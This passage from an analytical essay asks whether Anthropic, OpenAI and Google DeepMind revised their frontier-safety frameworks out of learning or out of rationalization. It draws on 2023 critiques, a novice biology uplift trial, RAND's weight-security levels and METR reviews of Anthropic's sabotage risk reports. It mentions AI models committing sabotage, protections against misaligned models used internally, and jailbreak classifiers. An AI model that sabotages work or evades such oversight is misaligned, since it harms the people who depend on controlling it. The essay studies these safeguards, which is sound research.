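| Google DeepMind | 7 (4) | 7 (6) | 4 |
| Total | 28 (15) | 18 (11) | 12 |

The invented rates from the earlier worked example show how little these totals can settle. If a rationalizing company loosens a rule in 85% of its changes and a learning company in 50%, Anthropic's 11 loosenings and 7 tightenings favour learning by about 13 to 1. But if its six unclear changes were all loosenings, the record would favour rationalization by about 1.8 to 1. At the same rates, OpenAI's record favours rationalization by only about 1.6 to 1.

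A company that wants to drop a demanding promise also has a good reason to announce easy new duties at the same time. Anthropic's duty to disclose redactions added almost no burden, since the company was already disclosing them. The trust's power to request outside reviews could be much more burdensome, because the trust can use it against management's wishes.

Anthropic's record looks less balanced when the changes are weighed by importance. Its general promise to hold back dangerous models gave the other rules much of their force. Two of its four major tightenings were new thresholds, added in 2024 and 2025, that a model could not pass without stricter safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise behind them, which affected more rules than any other change in the tables. When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic now has reporting duties and some more limited promises to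 keep, but it no longer has to stop in every case until it has made the model safe.

Google DeepMind looks better when the changes are weighted by importance, since most of its tightenings were major. The main reason for doubt is that it gradually moved away from putting development on hold. OpenAI looks worse because it removed or downgraded whole categories of danger and replaced promised audits with optional ones, while much of what it added was paperwork. The exception was its safeguards for dangerous models, including protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use.

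### How close were the deadlines?

The timing of a change is not very informative when the rule applies all the time. Anthropic was testing its models every few months, so any change to the testing rules would have come shortly before a test. Timing is more informative when a rule takes effect only after a particular event, and Anthropic changed three such rules when the event was close.

The first was its promise to prepare for the next level. In May 2024, Anthropic wrote that before doing anything that required ASL-3, it would publish a list of abilities too dangerous for ASL-3 and build tests for them. On 31 March 2025, it dropped the commitment to define those tests in advance, and it activated ASL-3 six to nine weeks later. But the same revision still described abilities that would require ASL-4, and Anthropic promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

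The insider change came even closer to the activation of ASL-3. When version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic wrote that all its models were still at ASL-2. It activated ASL-3 by the end of the month, at most 17 days later. By Karnofsky's account, some staff had read the old standard as covering such insiders, so the change removed a real obstacle at least for them.

Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack would become much more likely if large numbers of people could use an unprotected model. It considered a jailbreak that worked on every question more likely to give them that access than a theft by an employee. The argument is plausible, but it does not depend on anything that happened that spring. Anthropic could have made it six weeks earlier, when it published version 2.1, or in October 2024, when it set out which attackers ASL-3 had to stop.

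Anthropic had taken some insider risks seriously before. In May 2024, it wrote that its greatest security risk was someone compromising an insider's device, and it was introducing controls that required more than one person's approval. This is consistent with the later change, because a hacker with an employee's laptop is a different threat from a dishonest employee. But the earlier statement makes it less likely that the company had never thought about insiders.

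The third rule was the threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Early in February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that the judgement was uncomfortably subjective. Less than three weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one for AI systems that have the opportunity to commit sabotage, a danger that Anthropic must now discuss in its Risk Reports. This new requirement suggests that Anthropic was not trying to avoid the subject. But the change also spared it from having to decide whether its next model had reached a threshold that it could no longer assess clearly.

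In May 2024, Anthropic defended deciding in advance which test results would count as dangerous, as a protection against "production pressures". It gave up the practice less than five months later. Anthropic had already admitted in May that such thresholds might be "crude or arbitrary" and expressed interest in combining more kinds of evidence. But the reasons it gave in October were about accuracy and convenience, and it did not explain how it would now resist the pressures it had worried about. The internal critics and outside experts it added may have been meant to help with this, but Karnofsky's later account of the pressure to find models safe suggests that the worry was justified.

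OpenAI changed its rules when it expected them to start mattering. In April 2025, it wrote that its models had not yet been capable enough to pose severe risks, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave dangers lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

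The record supports her worry only in part. OpenAI kept biological weapons and cyberattacks in its framework, the dangers it used as examples of what was coming, and set out safeguards for both. It did not report how close its models were to the old High level for persuasion, so the framework does not show whether that rule was about to apply. The weaker testing of fine-tuned models is more suspicious, because it affects the dangers that OpenAI kept and could delay a model's official classification as High.

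Google DeepMind had aimed to have its first framework working by early 2025, but replaced it on 4 February that year. The new version dropped the fixed testing schedule at about the time the schedule should have been fully in place. The company wrote that it had already applied the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0. It may therefore have found the schedule impractical, but it did not say so.

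One innocent explanation for this pattern is that people read a rule most carefully when they are about to have to follow it. Engineers who had to build ASL-3 security would ask which thieves it had to stop, and might discover only then that colleagues had different answers. On this view, the lesson came from the approaching deadline rather than from a search for an excuse.

If developers learned by rereading their frameworks carefully, they should have found gaps as well as excessive demands. Anthropic's March 2025 revision fits that pattern, since it added a new weapons threshold and dropped a promise. Learning explains version 2.2 less well, because its only change made the coming deadline easier to meet.

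Anthropic also had an alternative. Its policy already included a provision for a model that needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, under which the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Anthropic could have used this provision and left the standard alone until it had finished or revised the insider protections. But it would have had to admit that it did not yet meet its own standard.

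## Had outsiders predicted the problems in 2023?

Within about three months of Anthropic's first framework, people had publicly warned of nearly every problem that the companies later described as a lesson. Several of the clearest warnings came from people who had developed or were promoting the idea of such frameworks. But nobody seems to have predicted a problem central to Karnofsky's case: that a standard far out of reach would make Anthropic's planning worse.

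A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay about version 3.0 wrote that people who say "I told you so" are credible only if they can link to where they said it. A fair count of predictions uses what people wrote between September and December 2023 and includes the predictions that failed.

### The original proposal and its escape clause

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy, when METR was still called ARC Evals. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Both groups could agree that a company should stop if tests showed its models were dangerous and otherwise continue. METR added in brackets that this depended on the tests being accurate enough.

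It was not sure that they would be. It called the science of testing for catastrophic risks "very new", and wrote that tests might never catch early signs of danger reliably without constantly raising false alarms. It also wrote that some abilities, such as automating AI research, might call for safeguards "very far from what can be achieved today", in which case a company might have to promise an indefinite pause.

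METR also worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones raced ahead, which could increase the risk. It therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a company keep building more powerful models without adequate safeguards, but only if it thought the danger from its rivals was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

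METR edited the post a month later, after readers worried that it seemed to offer these policies as a substitute for regulation. Critics had attacked the escape clause before the edit, so it was in the original version.

Anthropic's exception was narrower at first, covering only an extreme emergency. A reader commenting on Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), an essay defending the policies, later pointed out that Anthropic had also written that danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Anthropic widened the exception in 2024 and gave up the general promise in 2026. According to Karnofsky, if Anthropic now goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain in a Risk Report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. This requirement keeps much of METR's demand for openness but not its demand to try everything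 else first.

### Supporters and critics

Most people in the debate that followed thought advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagreed about whether voluntary policies would help.

Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, made the most confident case on 14 October. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to test what a model would try to do, but that with careful engineering companies could "reliably and robustly" test what it was able to do. He described a future in which companies adopted policies, governments turned them into hard regulation, and researchers eventually understood models well enough to test their intentions too. He presented this as one way things could go well and did not claim it would happen by default.

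He also thought companies would accept the strictest rules more easily because those rules applied only to future models, and companies give up possible future gains more willingly than present ones. By the same reasoning, they would want to escape the rules once the gains became real.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea's design, supported the policies with more reservations. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), published on 24 October, he called Anthropic's tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and expected protecting a model from determined states to be "extremely difficult". He noted that Anthropic could change its policy with its board's approval, and he would have preferred independent oversight. Three days later, in *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that the world should ideally pause AI development, but that policies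 for pausing under certain conditions could attract much wider support.

Simeon Campos, who was working on technical standards for AI, wrote the most thorough criticism. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) compared the policies with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, which starts by deciding how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic had written that a model at ASL-3 was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. He called METR's exception the "white knight clause" and thought it voided the commitments, because no AI company considers itself the bad guy.

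Habryka discussed Anthropic's policy that autumn with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). Both described the undefined ASL-4 as an IOU. Habryka distinguished a document that describes what a company expects to do from one that binds it. He had the impression that these policies were supposed to be binding, so he expected companies to avoid making real commitments in them.

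Others raised narrower points. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* found it unclear how the company would handle ambiguous results. Akash Wasil thought no voluntary policy could deal with a race unless governments intervened, though he agreed that Anthropic was right to admit it might break its promise in order to stop a reckless rival from causing a catastrophe. In December, Mowshowitz called both companies' commitments "real and costly" in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), but he thought OpenAI's would work only if the company honoured their spirit.

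| Lesson | Who reported it, and when | Clearest warning in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds are ambiguous | Anthropic, February 2026 | Vaniver, 28 October: the policy is unclear about ambiguous results |
| The science of testing is immature | Anthropic, May 2024 and February 2026 | METR, 26 September: tests may miss dangers or raise constant false alarms |
| No company can build the strongest safeguards alone | Anthropic, February 2026 | Karnofsky, 27 October: sufficient protection is "not realistic" if transformative AI comes within a few years |
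| Competitors may not follow | Google DeepMind, February 2025; OpenAI, April 2025; Anthropic, February 2026 | METR, 26 September: careless developers may race ahead |
| A company will need to rewrite its promises | Anthropic, October 2024 and February 2026 | Christiano, 24 October: changes need independent oversight |
| Retesting a model with its safeguards on can mislead | OpenAI, April 2025 | Mowshowitz, December: a company could adjust a model until it technically passes |
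| People judging the tests come under pressure | Karnofsky, February 2026 | Habryka, October or November: tests may not withstand the money at stake |

Anthropic gave one of these warnings itself, writing in its September 2023 announcement of the first policy that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". Other warnings came too late to count as 2023 predictions. For example, *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed thresholds that outsiders could verify, as Campos had, but it was published in 2024.

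### How close were the matches?

OpenAI's case is one of the closest matches between an outside prediction and a later problem. In 2023 it planned to score a model's dangerous abilities again after adding safeguards, and gave a hypothetical example in which safeguards reduced a model's persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. Mowshowitz replied that if the safeguards only made the model refuse political requests, it could still persuade people of many other dangerous things. Sixteen months later OpenAI called its way of judging safeguards flawed. Mowshowitz had also written of OpenAI's plans for safety drills and outside audits that this "works if you mean it, easy to ignore if you don't". A later critic found that OpenAI had ignored its promise of audits.

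Outsiders' predictions match Anthropic's account less closely on ambiguity. One reader of METR's proposal wrote in *Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice* that, without fundamental breakthroughs, tests could show that a model was dangerous but not that it was safe. Anthropic uses "zone of ambiguity" to mean that its tests could not convincingly show either. The inability to show danger did more harm to the original plan, because it left the company with little evidence to persuade governments.

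METR's escape clause depended on that missing evidence, because it required a company to say clearly that its models posed immediate catastrophic risks. Karnofsky now thinks the clause was based on an overestimate of how much the world would learn about the risks from tests.

A reader who disagreed with Vaniver thought companies could resolve the ambiguity by building a safety margin into their tests, so that a model would trigger the stricter safeguards before it became dangerous. Anthropic's policy already included such a margin, but nobody knew how to predict it with confidence, as the company admitted a year later. Outsiders had seen the problem in 2023, but some thought it was solved, and Anthropic learned that it wasn't by trying the solution.

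### Predictions that failed and problems nobody foresaw

Hubinger's confidence in tests now looks misplaced, though his claim may still be true in a narrow sense. A company may be able to measure reliably whether a model can answer hard questions about viruses but still not know whether it would help a novice make a weapon. Readers objected at the time, including one who commented under Hubinger's essay that testers would need methods as effective as any that people came up with later.

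His hope for hard regulation has only partly come true. Several governments now require frameworks, but California, for example, lets each company choose its own thresholds.

Critics made mistakes too. Campos expected the escape clause to undo the commitments, but Anthropic never used it. Instead, the company rewrote the policy when, by its own account, the situation covered by the clause had not arisen. Christiano's concern about who could approve changes was closer to what happened.

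Campos also doubted that companies would strengthen their first versions within a few years, because the only examples he could think of were industries like aviation, which had improved over decades, "crashes after crashes". He was too pessimistic about Google DeepMind, which tightened its framework in six major ways in two years. He may yet be right about the industry as a whole, since he asked for evidence over five years and only three have passed.

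It is too early to judge his most alarming figures. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and some said as high as 5%. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards about eighteen months ago. Even if 5% a year were right, humanity would have had about a 93% chance of surviving that long, so its survival is almost no evidence against the estimate.

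Habryka thought Anthropic's policy had little force. That was too harsh if Karnofsky is right that the policy drove much of the company's work against jailbreaks. Greenblatt gave roughly 60% odds that Anthropic would publish tests and fairly specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years if no model had reached ASL-3 by then. Habryka roughly agreed. Anthropic activated ASL-3 before the two years were up, so the forecast has no clear result. The company had still left ASL-4 largely undefined, however.

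Outsiders sometimes pushed for the opposite of what developers later said they had learned. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for promising to test its models every time effective computing power doubled, when Anthropic promised to do so only every time it quadrupled, though he recognised that thorough testing would be slow and expensive. Anthropic later concluded that frequent testing crowded out better testing, and OpenAI dropped its promise without giving a reason. Nobody in the main essays seems to have expected more powerful models to arrive before trials with human subjects finished.

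No one seems to have predicted the problem Karnofsky saw at ASL-4, where the standard was so demanding that staff lost their sense of urgency. METR had expected strict requirements to help companies decide which safeguards to work on first, which did happen with jailbreaks. The failure at ASL-4 is therefore the best candidate for something Anthropic could have learned only by running the policy, although outsiders have to rely largely on Karnofsky's account of it.

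Greenblatt's later comments show why it matters to judge predictions by what people wrote at the time. He wished he had said that AI companies probably would not pause on their own. He doubts he would have disagreed with this in 2023, and he may well be right, but he did not write it down then.

### What Karnofsky believed in 2023

In his 2026 essay, Karnofsky writes that he already thought in 2023 that no company could protect its model weights from state hackers if transformative AI came very soon. People often misremember what they foresaw, but his October 2023 essay supports his account and goes further. He thought there was a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years, and wrote that if it came that soon, it was "not realistic" to have sufficient safeguards of any kind in time. He argued that security could take years to build, that nobody could say when the necessary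 scientific breakthroughs would come, and that even decades might not be enough. He disclosed at the start of the 2023 essay that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

He now gives three reasons for having promoted such demanding standards anyway. He assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would object to anything impossible. He also thought that some goals that looked impossible might prove achievable. Finally, even when he was fairly sure a goal was out of reach, he thought it was good for people to agree that it was desirable and start working towards it. They could "figure something out" later if powerful AI came early and governments had not acted.

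Both of those conditions now look likely to hold. Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable chance of the relevant abilities within two years, and no government has required the safeguards. For Karnofsky, then, version 3.0 looks like a decision he had postponed. He did not need experience with the policy to see that the goal was probably unreachable. He also did not invent the difficulty to escape the promise, because he had described it publicly when the promise was a month old and required very little of Anthropic.

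Karnofsky says he was surprised that people came to see the policies as hard promises that would be very difficult to revise. Yet Habryka had described much the same impression in the autumn of 2023, when he called the policies a "no-take-backsies" kind of thing. Karnofsky could have known that some readers understood them this way, but he could hardly have known how many would, or that Anthropic's own staff would encourage this reading.

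He did not yet work at Anthropic in 2023, so his views then were not the company's. But Anthropic says it also recognised from the start that meeting the highest standards on its own would be hard. Its leaders also had doubts about pausing. In October 2023, according to a comment under Hubinger's essay, Amodei told an interviewer that the idea of simply stopping "doesn't make much sense to me". But he was talking about stopping indefinitely or for a fixed period, whereas Anthropic had just promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

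Karnofsky was much more open about the difficulty than Anthropic was in its policy of May 2025, which presented the required safeguards as achievable with enough money and planning. The company may have meant the safeguards it was about to activate, but it did not add that people close to the policy had long doubted whether Anthropic could meet the higher standards in time.

### How much does an early warning prove?

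When people with different interests all describe a problem before a company has any reason to use it as an excuse, the problem is probably real. This is evidence against the crudest charge of rationalization, that in 2026 Anthropic made up its difficulties. It also means the company cannot reasonably say that nobody could have foreseen them.

But a company can know that a risk exists without knowing how large it is. In his November 2023 remarks for Anthropic, *UK AI Safety Summit*, Amodei compared AI models to cars that might suddenly develop a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost. He clearly knew that the dangers were hard to predict, but he could not have known from this whether Anthropic's tests would give unclear answers in one difficult case or in most. Even the long biology trial that the company supported did not settle that question.

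The same is true of writing good rules. Zach Stein-Perlman's *ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) introduced METR's proposal to readers of LessWrong. A later review of the post concluded that nobody knew how to write a policy that was sure to avoid being either far too aggressive or very weak. People could suspect this in 2023, but they had only two policies to judge by, neither more than a few months old.

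Anthropic, however, did not need to run tests to learn that some developers might not adopt similar policies. Anyone could see that in 2023, and METR wrote its escape clause for that reason. Anthropic could still have been surprised by how little governments did, but it would have learned that from the news. The early warnings therefore do little to undermine the companies' lessons about testing, but they make the lesson about competitors look more like a known objection that Anthropic decided to accept once its promise was about to become difficult to keep.

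### Which remedies did the companies adopt?

A company that accepts its critics' diagnosis should at least consider their remedies. The critics of 2023 suggested many, and the companies adopted some, though it is unclear whether they got the ideas from these critics.

| Remedy proposed in 2023 | What the companies did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Say separately which measures would be enough, and ask governments to require them (Campos) | Anthropic did this in version 3.0 | Yes |
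| Promise to follow those measures if all large rivals do too (Campos) | Anthropic promises to hold back if its main rivals can all make a strong safety argument and it cannot | Partly |
| Define acceptable risk as a probability of harm (Campos) | All three still define thresholds mainly by what models can do | No |
| Have independent experts estimate the risk and publish their methods (Campos) | Anthropic requires outside review in some cases; OpenAI uses it when it thinks it necessary | Partly |
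| Put changes to the policy under independent oversight (Christiano) | Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Mostly not |
| Give safety staff and advisers a veto (Mowshowitz) | OpenAI's leadership still decides, though the board can overrule it | No |
| Lower OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Mowshowitz) | OpenAI did so in 2025 | Yes |

Version 3.0 is close to part of what Campos wanted. He had suggested that companies present their policies as the best they could do alone in a race, state that they could not show this was sufficient, and refer readers elsewhere for what would be sufficient. Anthropic's current policy opens with recommendations for the whole industry, and its commitments about competitors are in an appendix. The new structure is harder to dismiss as an excuse because a harsh critic had proposed something similar before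 Anthropic needed an excuse. But Campos wanted companies to admit their limits from the start, and Anthropic did so after more than two years in which many people had trusted it partly because it seemed to promise more.

OpenAI's new threshold for cyberattacks is also to its credit, because a company that wanted only to loosen its rules would have kept the old wording. The original covered only a model that could attack all software projects. Mowshowitz wanted to replace "all" with a majority or less, and the new definition, which Astra met in 2026, is closer to that.

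Most of the remedies the companies left out would have given outsiders, or their own safety staff, power over the leadership's decisions. Some of these remedies had problems. Campos pointed out that American regulators expect a reactor design to damage its core no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the nuclear industry began making such estimates when it still understood accidents poorly. But he admitted that people understand reactors far better than AI models. If the companies had published probabilities in 2023, the numbers might have been little better than guesses.

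This explanation accounts less well for why Anthropic did not adopt Christiano's proposal, because independent oversight of changes to the policy would not have required better tests, cooperation from rivals or new laws. Karnofsky's worry about showing secret material to outside reviewers applies much less here, since Anthropic publishes the text of its policy. Finding suitable overseers would still have been difficult, and Christiano did not say who they should be. But if the main lesson was that first drafts go wrong and companies must be free to correct them, that was also a reason to have someone independent judge the corrections.

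## Are the lessons specific enough to check?

Most of Anthropic's lessons are specific enough to check, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind stated few testable ones. Where public records exist, Anthropic's factual claims hold up fairly well, though some support a weaker conclusion than the one it drew. Outside reviewers have had unusually close access to Anthropic since 2025, but they have used it to judge the risk from current models and do not seem to have tested the company's account of its past.

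### Sorting the claims

Anyone can check some claims against public documents. For example, Anthropic cites a report on computer security, and a reader can check RAND (2024) to see whether the company represents it fairly. Checking other claims requires access to a company's records. Anthropic disclosed in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late, and only someone with its schedules and test logs could confirm that. Testing a claim about what AI enables people to do, or about what would have happened without a policy, requires an experiment or some substitute for one. Some statements are so general that no record could prove them wrong.

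| Claim | What a check requires | Record that would confirm or refute it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" | Public documents | Publication dates | Fair for OpenAI (three months), generous for Google DeepMind (eight) |
| Anthropic, 2026: RAND calls its top security standard "currently not possible" | Public documents | RAND's report | True, but the old policy did not clearly require that standard |
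| OpenAI, 2025: advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often | Public documents for the pace, access for the cause | Release dates and training records | The dates fit |
| Flynn and colleagues, 2025: Google DeepMind sharpened its threshold definitions | Public documents | The old and new wording | Doubtful, since two thresholds lost their figures |
| Anthropic, 2024: testing every three months crowded out better testing | Access | Schedules, staff hours and postponed projects | No outside check published |
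| Anthropic, 2024: it finished some evaluations three days late | Access | Test logs and the original schedule | No outside check published |
| Anthropic, 2024: about 8% of employees worked on security or related areas | Access | Staff lists and the company's definition of such work | No outside check published |
| OpenAI, 2025: its automated tests can keep up with faster releases | Access | Test logs for each release | No outside check published |
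| Anthropic, 2026: the evidence on biological risk is ambiguous | Experiment | Laboratory trials with novices | Supported for models from mid-2025 |
| Anthropic, 2026: its policy led it to build stronger safeguards | Experiment, or a substitute | Internal plans and comparisons with other companies | Some support |
| OpenAI, 2025: it had "learned a great deal" | Too vague | None | Nothing to test |
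| Flynn and colleagues, 2025: Google DeepMind used "lessons learned from implementing previous versions" | Too vague | None | Nothing to test |

OpenAI's claim about its pace is the most useful of its three claims. Its post names six releases for which it had published safety findings, and four of them (Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5) came out in January and February 2025. That is consistent with a faster pace, although two months is a short record. Only OpenAI's training records could show how much of the increase came from advances in reasoning.

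Google DeepMind's claim about sharper definitions is weaker, because a threshold without a figure is harder for outsiders to apply. The company may still have become clearer about which dangers it cares about most.

### The testing schedule and the disclosed lapses

Anthropic says that testing every three months "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive tests and better methods. To check this, an outsider would need the testing teams' calendars, a record of their hours and a list of the projects they postponed. The claim would look weak if the teams usually finished early or spent the time they later gained on something other than testing.

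The trade-off between frequent tests and good ones also depends on how many people did the work. A company that could have hired more testers wasn't really forced to choose. A reviewer would therefore want to know whether the teams asked for more staff and what the company's leaders told them.

The public evidence is thin. In its long May 2024 account, Anthropic mentioned the three-month schedule without complaint. But it described trials with human subjects as time-intensive, which is consistent with the complaint it made five months later.

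Anthropic described its lapses more exactly, and in the October 2024 announcement it defended three of the four it had admitted. It said it had used the three extra days to improve the late evaluations, and that the tests it had substituted for some placeholders were more accurate. Standard techniques might have improved its models' performance slightly in some evaluations, but Anthropic said the models were still far enough from the thresholds.

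Someone with access could confirm most of this quickly. They could check the delay against old logs and rerun the evaluations with better techniques to see how much the scores rose. Confirming that the list was complete would be harder. Anthropic carried out the review itself and reported "a small number of instances" in which it fell short, so an outsider would also need to see what it had considered but left out.

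Readers would learn little about Anthropic's larger decisions even from a complete list, because a company can describe a three-day delay precisely and still poorly understand why it later dropped its most important promise.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic bases its zone of ambiguity partly on the long laboratory trial that it supported but did not name. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) probably describe this trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which came out six days before version 3.0. They thank four Anthropic employees for helping to design and run their trial, along with staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies.

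The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants used harmless materials to practise skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

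The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

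The trial was also less sensitive than the researchers had hoped, because so few people finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that AI could do. The trial also didn't test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so even a high success rate would not have shown that novices could make a weapon.

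Anthropic was therefore right to call the results ambiguous, if this was the trial it meant. Tests on computers make the evidence look even more mixed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. A model can evidently help people answer biology questions without helping them nearly as much in the lab.

Anthropic's complaint about slow studies is also accurate. The researchers had to add GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.6 by the time they published. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), described the findings as a snapshot of mid-2025 and said they had surprised many experts.

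The dates are less helpful to the case for learning. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the month before the trial began. Karnofsky had started pushing for the changes in version 3.0 three months before that. The trial cannot have prompted his proposal, though a clear result might have changed the company's decision. If AI had made novices several times more successful, Anthropic would have had much better evidence to show governments and a better reason to keep its old thresholds. Planning documents from 2025 might show whether anyone at the company thought the result could affect the decision.

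Anthropic has since described this kind of evidence more confidently. In the October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei defended the company's strict biological safeguards partly by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials". He may have meant newer trials with more capable models. Outsiders should want to see the results, because strong evidence of danger would weaken one of Anthropic's main reasons for rewriting the policy.

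### Which security level did RAND call impossible?

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and described five levels of security for model weights, according to the attackers that each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specified |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort | None specified |
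| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Four |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Eight |

RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic quotes this accurately and makes clear that it applies to SL5. RAND did not call SL4 impossible, but to reach it a company would have to accept large losses of convenience and productivity, and might have to change how it sets up its data centres.

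The distinction matters because the promise Anthropic dropped did not clearly require SL5. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected its most dangerous models to need ASL-4 security, meant to protect against state-backed thieves, and thought a model that dramatically sped up AI progress might need something stronger. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for comparable dangers. SL5, which Anthropic cited as impossible, is higher than the level it now generally recommends.

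Anthropic could reasonably reply that nobody knows whether the measures RAND lists for SL4 would be enough. Some of the experts thought even the SL3 measures could stop every kind of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also warned that some measures for the highest level might take years, which is closer to Karnofsky's argument that Anthropic would run out of time.

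But Anthropic did not learn any of this by running its policy. RAND's report was available by June 2024, eleven months before the company described the safeguards it required as achievable. In the report, RAND thanks Karnofsky for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, researchers behind the report have proposed a national effort to reach SL5. Their proposal supports Anthropic's view that a company could not reach that level alone, but suggests that they don't consider it permanently out of reach.

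### Did the policy produce the jailbreak defences?

Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Nobody can observe the same company without the policy, so the best available test of this claim would be to check internal documents from before the classifiers succeeded. Budgets, staffing requests or project plans might cite the standard as the reason for the work.

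It would also help to compare these defences with Anthropic's work on serious dangers that the policy did not cover. If the company progressed just as fast on those, the policy probably made little difference.

One public document supports Anthropic's claim. In May 2024, a year before it activated ASL-3, the company described its plans for classifiers in the part of its retrospective about meeting that standard. It therefore linked classifiers to the standard long before it had to defend the policy's record. Karnofsky's praise for the old policy also supports the claim.

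The behaviour of other companies could support either side. Anthropic says some have since introduced similar classifiers, and counts this as a success for its example. But if companies with different policies built the same kind of defence, Anthropic might have built it without its policy. Internal plans at those companies could show whether they were following Anthropic or had already begun work on classifiers.

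### Does vagueness suggest rationalization?

In their announcements, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave no example of a rule that had failed. OpenAI could have been more specific, because its framework included a technical criticism of its earlier way of judging safeguards.

A short post can be specific, as Anthropic showed by describing three of its lapses in two sentences. Secrecy hardly explains why Google DeepMind could not say whether its testing schedule had worked, though it is a good reason to withhold details of a weapons test or a security system.

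Legal caution is more plausible. If a company admits that it broke its own policy, the admission could hurt it in court. Both posts came out before California's governor signed the law requiring developers to follow their frameworks, but companies also worry about other kinds of lawsuits. Google's parent company is publicly traded, and Google's lawyers may have had good reasons to prefer a general statement.

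Vagueness is weak evidence of rationalization, because an honest company with cautious lawyers could publish much the same post as a company that had learned nothing. But readers have no reason to give a company credit for lessons it won't describe. Google DeepMind's stricter rules count in its favour because of what they require, but its unexplained reference to lessons adds almost nothing.

### What outside reviewers have examined

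METR has done most of the published checking at Anthropic. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on sabotage, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of taking actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and an internal team's draft critique, interviewed key employees, and agreed with that assessment.

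In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. During the review, Anthropic also gave METR a revised report, and METR expected the public version to become similar to it.

Two months later, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's first Risk Report in which the company argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to point out which conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see.

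Anthropic published another Risk Report in August. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. According to his summary, by late October METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but affirmed that the risk was low. A company's lessons could likewise be correct even if its argument for them is poor.

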